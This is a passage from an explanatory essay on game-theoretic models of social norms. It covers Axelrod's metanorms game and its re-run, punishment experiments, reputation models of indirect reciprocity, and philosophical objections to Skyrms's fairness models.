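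Selection depends on players' relative scores, so a penalty is large enough to stop defection if it removes the defector's lead over the others. Before any punishment, a defection puts the defector 4 points ahead, since the defector gains 3 and the others lose 1 each. If the chance of being seen is S and everyone has vengefulness V, the defector loses 19 × 9 × SV = 171SV on average, and each of the others loses 2SV by punishing. The average lead is therefore 4 − 169SV. When V is one-half, the defector comes out ahead only if the chance of being seen is below about 5 per cent. When V is below 4/169, about 2.4 per cent, the defector comes out ahead even if everyone is certain to see the defection.

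Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, his term for a norm under which people also punish those who fail to punish. He took the idea from a Texas lynching in 1930. As the mob burned down a courthouse with the prisoner inside, one man said it was a shame, and someone knocked him down with a bottle. In the metanorms game, a player who sees a defection and lets it pass may be punished by each player who notices, losing 9 points each time, while each punisher again loses 2. Players therefore protect themselves by punishing defectors. In all five runs, vengefulness quickly rose to high levels, boldness fell, and a norm against defection took hold. Axelrod added that this required enough vengefulness at the start.

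### A million generations

Axelrod based his conclusions on five runs of 100 generations for each game. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which took far more computing power than anyone had in 1986. In the simple norms game, the norm against defection collapsed almost every time, as Axelrod had concluded. In the metanorms game, nearly every run had the norm after 100 generations, but most had lost it by the end.

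The norm fails because its success weakens the pressure to punish. When hardly anyone is bold, the only defections are those that people are very unlikely to see. A player who sees one and ignores it is also unlikely to be noticed, so the threat of punishment for not punishing has little effect. If nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect players' scores and can drift downwards by chance. Mice accumulated among Retaliators in the same way in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation. When a bold player eventually appears, too few punishers may remain to sustain the norm.

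Galán and Izquierdo then varied the details of the metanorms game:

| Change to the metanorms game | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| None | The norm usually collapses, but slowly |
| One-tenth as many random changes of strategy | It collapses much sooner and rarely recovers |
| Punishing non-punishers takes a tenth as much from both sides | It collapses quickly |
| A defector gains 10 points instead of 3 | It survives in almost all runs |
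| Each place in the next generation goes to the better of two randomly chosen players | It collapses quickly and almost always |

The fourth result is odd because a greater temptation to defect protects the norm. When defecting gains a player 10, the best level of boldness in a fully vengeful population rises from 4/169 to 11/169. People then see more defections, so those who let them pass are caught more often and vengefulness stays high. Random changes help similarly, by continually producing bold players for the others to punish.

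Axelrod's payoffs were also extreme. In one round, a player can gain at most 3 points by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others, since 18 players may each punish 19 such failures. Galán and Izquierdo thought a weaker penalty was more realistic, and cited Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's remark that people grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom at those who don't complain about the lateness.

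The most important assumption in the metanorms game is that each player is equally vengeful toward defectors and non-punishers. Axelrod guessed that the two kinds of anger go together in real people, but had no evidence. If they can vary separately, a player can save points by punishing defectors but ignoring non-punishers. Once enough players do this, players no longer need to punish defectors to avoid being punished themselves. The game therefore shows only that punishing non-punishers can sustain a norm for a while under particular conditions.

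### Why anyone punishes

As in Axelrod's game, when punishment maintains a rule that benefits everyone, people who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others do best. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017) describes this problem in groups that contribute to a common fund. Punishers earn slightly less than contributors who don't punish, so punishers become rarer. Defectors then face less punishment, and in the end almost nobody contributes.

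In 1992 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson found a solution to this problem that works in groups of any size. Their "moralistic" strategies cooperate, punish anyone who doesn't cooperate, and punish anyone who fails to punish. If punishment is severe enough, such a strategy is evolutionarily stable. The single rule "punish whoever breaks the rules, including this one" removes the need for separate norms about punishing non-punishers, punishing those who don't punish them, and so on. When everyone complies, nobody has to punish anyone except after a mistake.

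But the argument works just as well for harmful rules. Suppose a custom requires each of 20 villagers to give up something worth 5, and each of the others takes 1 from anyone who refuses. Refusing saves 5 and loses 19, so everyone complies, whether the sacrifice maintains an irrigation channel or is a pointless and painful ritual. Boyd and Richerson concluded that moralistic strategies can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it helps the group.

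The Texas mob fits this conclusion. Axelrod also simulated a norm between unequal groups of 20 white and 10 black players. A white player lost 3 points when punished by a black player, while a punished black player lost 9. Greater numbers and power helped the white group only when its members punished each other for not punishing. Otherwise they too left enforcement to someone else.

If punishment can support almost any rule, the rule a group ends up with must depend on something else, such as the group's history or competition with other groups. The stability of punishment also doesn't explain how it begins, because a lone moralist in a group of defectors would have to punish everybody.

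Punishers may gain from being known as punishers. In a model that De and colleagues describe, players sometimes learn before they act whether the person watching them punishes. Opportunists cooperate when they know they would be punished for defecting, so players with a reputation for punishing defectors get more cooperation. Players can punish defectors, cooperators, everyone or no one, and they have four ways of deciding whether to contribute, which makes 16 strategies. In simulations, most players came to contribute, largely out of opportunism, and to punish only defectors.

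De and colleagues then let people punish offences against others, which is harder to explain because the punisher has lost nothing from them. In populations of 1,000 on a network, such punishment spread only if people dealt mainly with a few others and rarely moved away. Under those conditions, neighbours who punish make everyone around them cooperate, and earn more as a result.

### Punishment in the laboratory

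In a 2002 experiment with 240 students, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people punish others when they can't gain from it. The students played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a common fund, where every token earned 0.4 tokens for each member. If all four gave everything, each would end the round with 32 tokens, but a student who gave nothing while the others gave everything would end with 44. In half of the rounds, students could then punish other members by paying one token for every three they took away. No one met the same person twice, so a punisher couldn't benefit from the offender's better behaviour later.

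About 84 per cent of students punished at least once, and in about three-quarters of punishments, someone who had given more than the average punished someone who had given less. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of students gave at least 15 tokens, while in the last round without it, about three-quarters gave 5 or fewer.

Punishment also destroys money. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each token spent on punishment takes three from the person punished, so the two together lose four. In 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared groups that stayed together for 10 rounds with groups that did so for 50. The option to punish reduced earnings in the short version and raised them in the long one, because after a while the threat of punishment was usually enough to sustain cooperation.

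That same year Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported results from a similar game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. When members could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens out of 20 in Boston and 17.7 in Copenhagen down to 6.9 in Riyadh and 5.7 in Athens.

Much of the difference came from what Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who gave as much as they did or more. It was rare in Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat. Some of it may have been revenge by people who suspected that generous members had punished them earlier. Where it was common, the option to punish did little to raise contributions. Antisocial punishment was also more common where trust in the rule of law was weak and people more readily excused fare-dodging and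 tax evasion. These are correlations across only 16 groups of students, but they are evidence against the idea that punishment alone produces cooperation.

Other experiments support Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can uphold bad rules too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Klaus Abbink and colleagues (2017), in which punishment by other group members kept inefficient norms in place. It also describes an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl in which, without punishment, all groups drifted towards giving nothing. When punishment was possible, some groups enforced the largest possible contributions, while others enforced some rule about fair shares.

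Laboratory experiments may make people seem more willing to punish than they are. Students in these experiments can punish each other anonymously, at little expense and without fear of a fight. In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala reviewed studies of small societies and found little evidence that individuals sacrifice much to punish wrongdoers. People more often gossip about, mock or avoid wrongdoers, which requires much less sacrifice.

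### A good name

Avoiding a cheat may require no sacrifice. Axelrod pointed out that people who refuse to deal with someone known for breaking promises punish that person while acting in their own interest. This works only if others learn who has cheated, and in 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori studied how widely that information must spread.

In Kandori's model, members of a community meet a new partner at random in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the simplest case they know only what has happened to them. Suppose everyone cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everybody. In a community of 20, one defection then spreads to about four people by the second round, 12 by the fourth and 17 by the fifth. A cheat soon has nobody left to exploit, so players who care enough about the future do better not to cheat, even if no one would know who the cheat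 was. But a single mistake destroys cooperation in the whole community, and in a large one defection spreads back to the cheat too slowly to deter cheating.

Cooperation is much easier to sustain if people carry a visible mark of their recent conduct. Kandori showed that a community can then punish a cheat for a fixed number of rounds before returning to cooperation, and he proved a version of the folk theorem for such communities.

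The biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund turned this into an evolutionary model in 1998. One person can give up a payoff c to give another a benefit b, and the two never meet with their roles reversed. Theorists call such help indirect reciprocity because the reward comes from someone else. Each person has a score that rises when they help and falls when they refuse, and others help those whose scores are high enough.

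Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the other person has a record of refusing, and let q be the chance of knowing someone's record. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, a person who gives and receives help equally often gains 2 for each act given and received. Someone who never helps gains 3 whenever the potential helper doesn't know their record, an average of 3(1 − q), which is less than 2 if q is above 1/3. In general, helping resists exploitation if q > c/b, where c is the helper's loss and b is the recipient's gain. Between regular partners, the chance of another round plays a similar part.

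In 2000 Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski found that people behave somewhat like this. Students could give money to others who had no way to repay them, and they gave more often to those who had been generous to someone else.

Under Nowak and Sigmund's simple score, a person who refuses to help a known cheat loses points just like a person who refuses out of greed. Helping everyone is therefore safer, which lets cheats return. In his 1986 book, Robert Sugden had already described a better rule under which people keep their good standing if they refuse someone who doesn't deserve help.

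Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all the rules that work. They let the judgement of an act depend on whether the person helped, that person's previous reputation, and the reputation of the person who needed help. Each of these can take two values, so there are eight kinds of act, which a rule can call good or bad in 256 ways. Combined with 16 ways of deciding whom to help, that makes 4,096 possibilities. In 2004 they reported that only eight could maintain a high level of cooperation and keep out all rivals. Others have since called them the leading eight. They agree on these points:

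- Anyone who helps a good person becomes good.
- Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad.
- A good person who refuses a bad person stays good.

The eight rules differ only in whether a person earns a good or bad name in three cases: when a good person helps a bad one, when a bad person helps another bad one, and when a bad person refuses to help another bad one. Two possible judgements in each case give eight rules. Under all of them, someone who fails by mistake to help a good person loses their good name, but can regain it by helping the next good person.

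These results assume that everyone agrees about who is good. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues instead let people form private opinions from what they saw, sometimes wrongly. Suppose Anna thinks Carl is bad and refuses him, while Ben thinks Carl is good. Ben now thinks Anna is bad and refuses her. Dora, who still thinks well of Anna, concludes that Ben is bad. One mistake can spread this way until people's opinions have little to do with how others behave. Most of the leading eight were not stable under these conditions, and even where one of them evolved, frequent errors could greatly reduce cooperation.

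Later work has looked for ways to restore agreement about people's reputations. In 2024 Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues showed that enough gossip can do so. The same year, Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues found that agreement can arise without gossip if each person judges others on several observations and tolerates an occasional bad act, a rule they summed up as "look twice, forgive once". In 2025 Nikoleta Glynatsi, Hilbe and Yohsuke Murase worked out exact conditions for a rule to be stable when people make errors but share their opinions. The leading eight again proved stable, and the same conditions can be applied to models where people may also pay to punish.

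### Does a model of behaviour explain a norm?

Philosophers have raised two objections to explanations of this kind, both about Brian Skyrms's work on fairness. In Skyrms's 1996 model, two people each demand a share of a cake, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Some members of the population always demand a third, some a half and some two-thirds, and those who get more cake have more offspring. Of these strategies, only demanding half is evolutionarily stable, and from most starting points everyone comes to demand half. Skyrms suggested this was perhaps the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice.

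D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, pointed out that the outcome depends heavily on the starting point and on who meets whom. A population can also settle with half its members greedy and half modest. Each type then averages a third of a cake, while a rare fair player averages a quarter, because it gets half a cake only from modest players. Skyrms could eliminate this outcome by assuming that players meet their own type more often than by chance. If a fifth of meetings are arranged between players of the same type, a rare fair player meets another fair one a fifth of the time and a modest one half the time. It then averages 0.35 of a cake, slightly more than a third, so fairness spreads.

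But people who know each other can choose their partners, and a greedy person would look for modest partners and avoid greedy ones, which has the opposite effect. D'Arms and colleagues also asked what real situation the game represents, since in real life no referee takes the cake when the demands are too high. They allowed that food might spoil while people argue, or that a fight might use up its value, but that happens mostly between acquaintances, for whom it is wrong to assume random meetings. They proposed that such explanations should model situations that were common when the behaviour evolved, give the same result under varied assumptions, and not depend on one particular process of inheritance or learning.

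Skyrms and J. McKenzie Alexander later placed the players on networks, where each copies a successful neighbour. According to Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, fair division is again the likely outcome, and Kevin Zollman found that it sometimes evolves more easily when players face two games together than when they face either one alone. So fair division doesn't depend on a single way of deciding who meets whom. Each such model still needs this kind of checking, as the re-run of Axelrod's game showed.

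The other objection would remain even if every model agreed. A population in which everyone demands half behaves as if it had a norm of fairness, but the model does not represent any belief that people ought to demand half. Some modellers call the behaviour itself a norm. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, use the term "behavioral norm" when the great majority of two groups behave in the same way. In *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017), norms are two actions in a game that rewards people for matching. By Bicchieri's definition, these are at most conventions.

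D'Arms argued in 2000 that such models may explain too much. If people learn to demand half because greedy demands bring lower payoffs, they don't need guilt, yet guilt is part of what a theory of morality should explain. Alexander came to a similar view of his own simulations in 2007. Whatever a modeller calls the strategies, he wrote, the model shows only why people act as if they were punishing wrongdoers, not why they really punish.

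Volkov replies that a modeller can represent a motive as well as an action. Psychologists often describe an emotion by what sets it off and what it inclines a person to do. Anger, for example, follows unfair treatment and makes people want to correct the offender even when doing so leaves them worse off. A modeller can write this as a rule that changes how a person values outcomes, then test whether people with the rule do better than people without it. Volkov sketches a network in which players with and without anger play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The evolving tastes for revenge in Güth and Yaari's approach work in much the same way. Volkov concedes that no model can show that anybody feels anything, and claims only that emotion gives modellers one definite account of morality to explain.

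Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires expectations, and emotions are not expectations. Models of reputation come closer, because their players judge whether a refusal was justified and act on what others will think of them. So does a model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ryan Muldoon, Chiara Lisciandra and Stephan Hartmann, in which people suspect that some rule may exist and over-interpret what others do until they "discover" a norm that was never there. Bicchieri's *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (2010), written partly in answer to Skyrms and Zollman, discusses how models of emerging norms should explain the formation of normative expectations. Her definition takes those expectations as given, and the Stanford entry, revised in 2023, still lists their origin as an open question.
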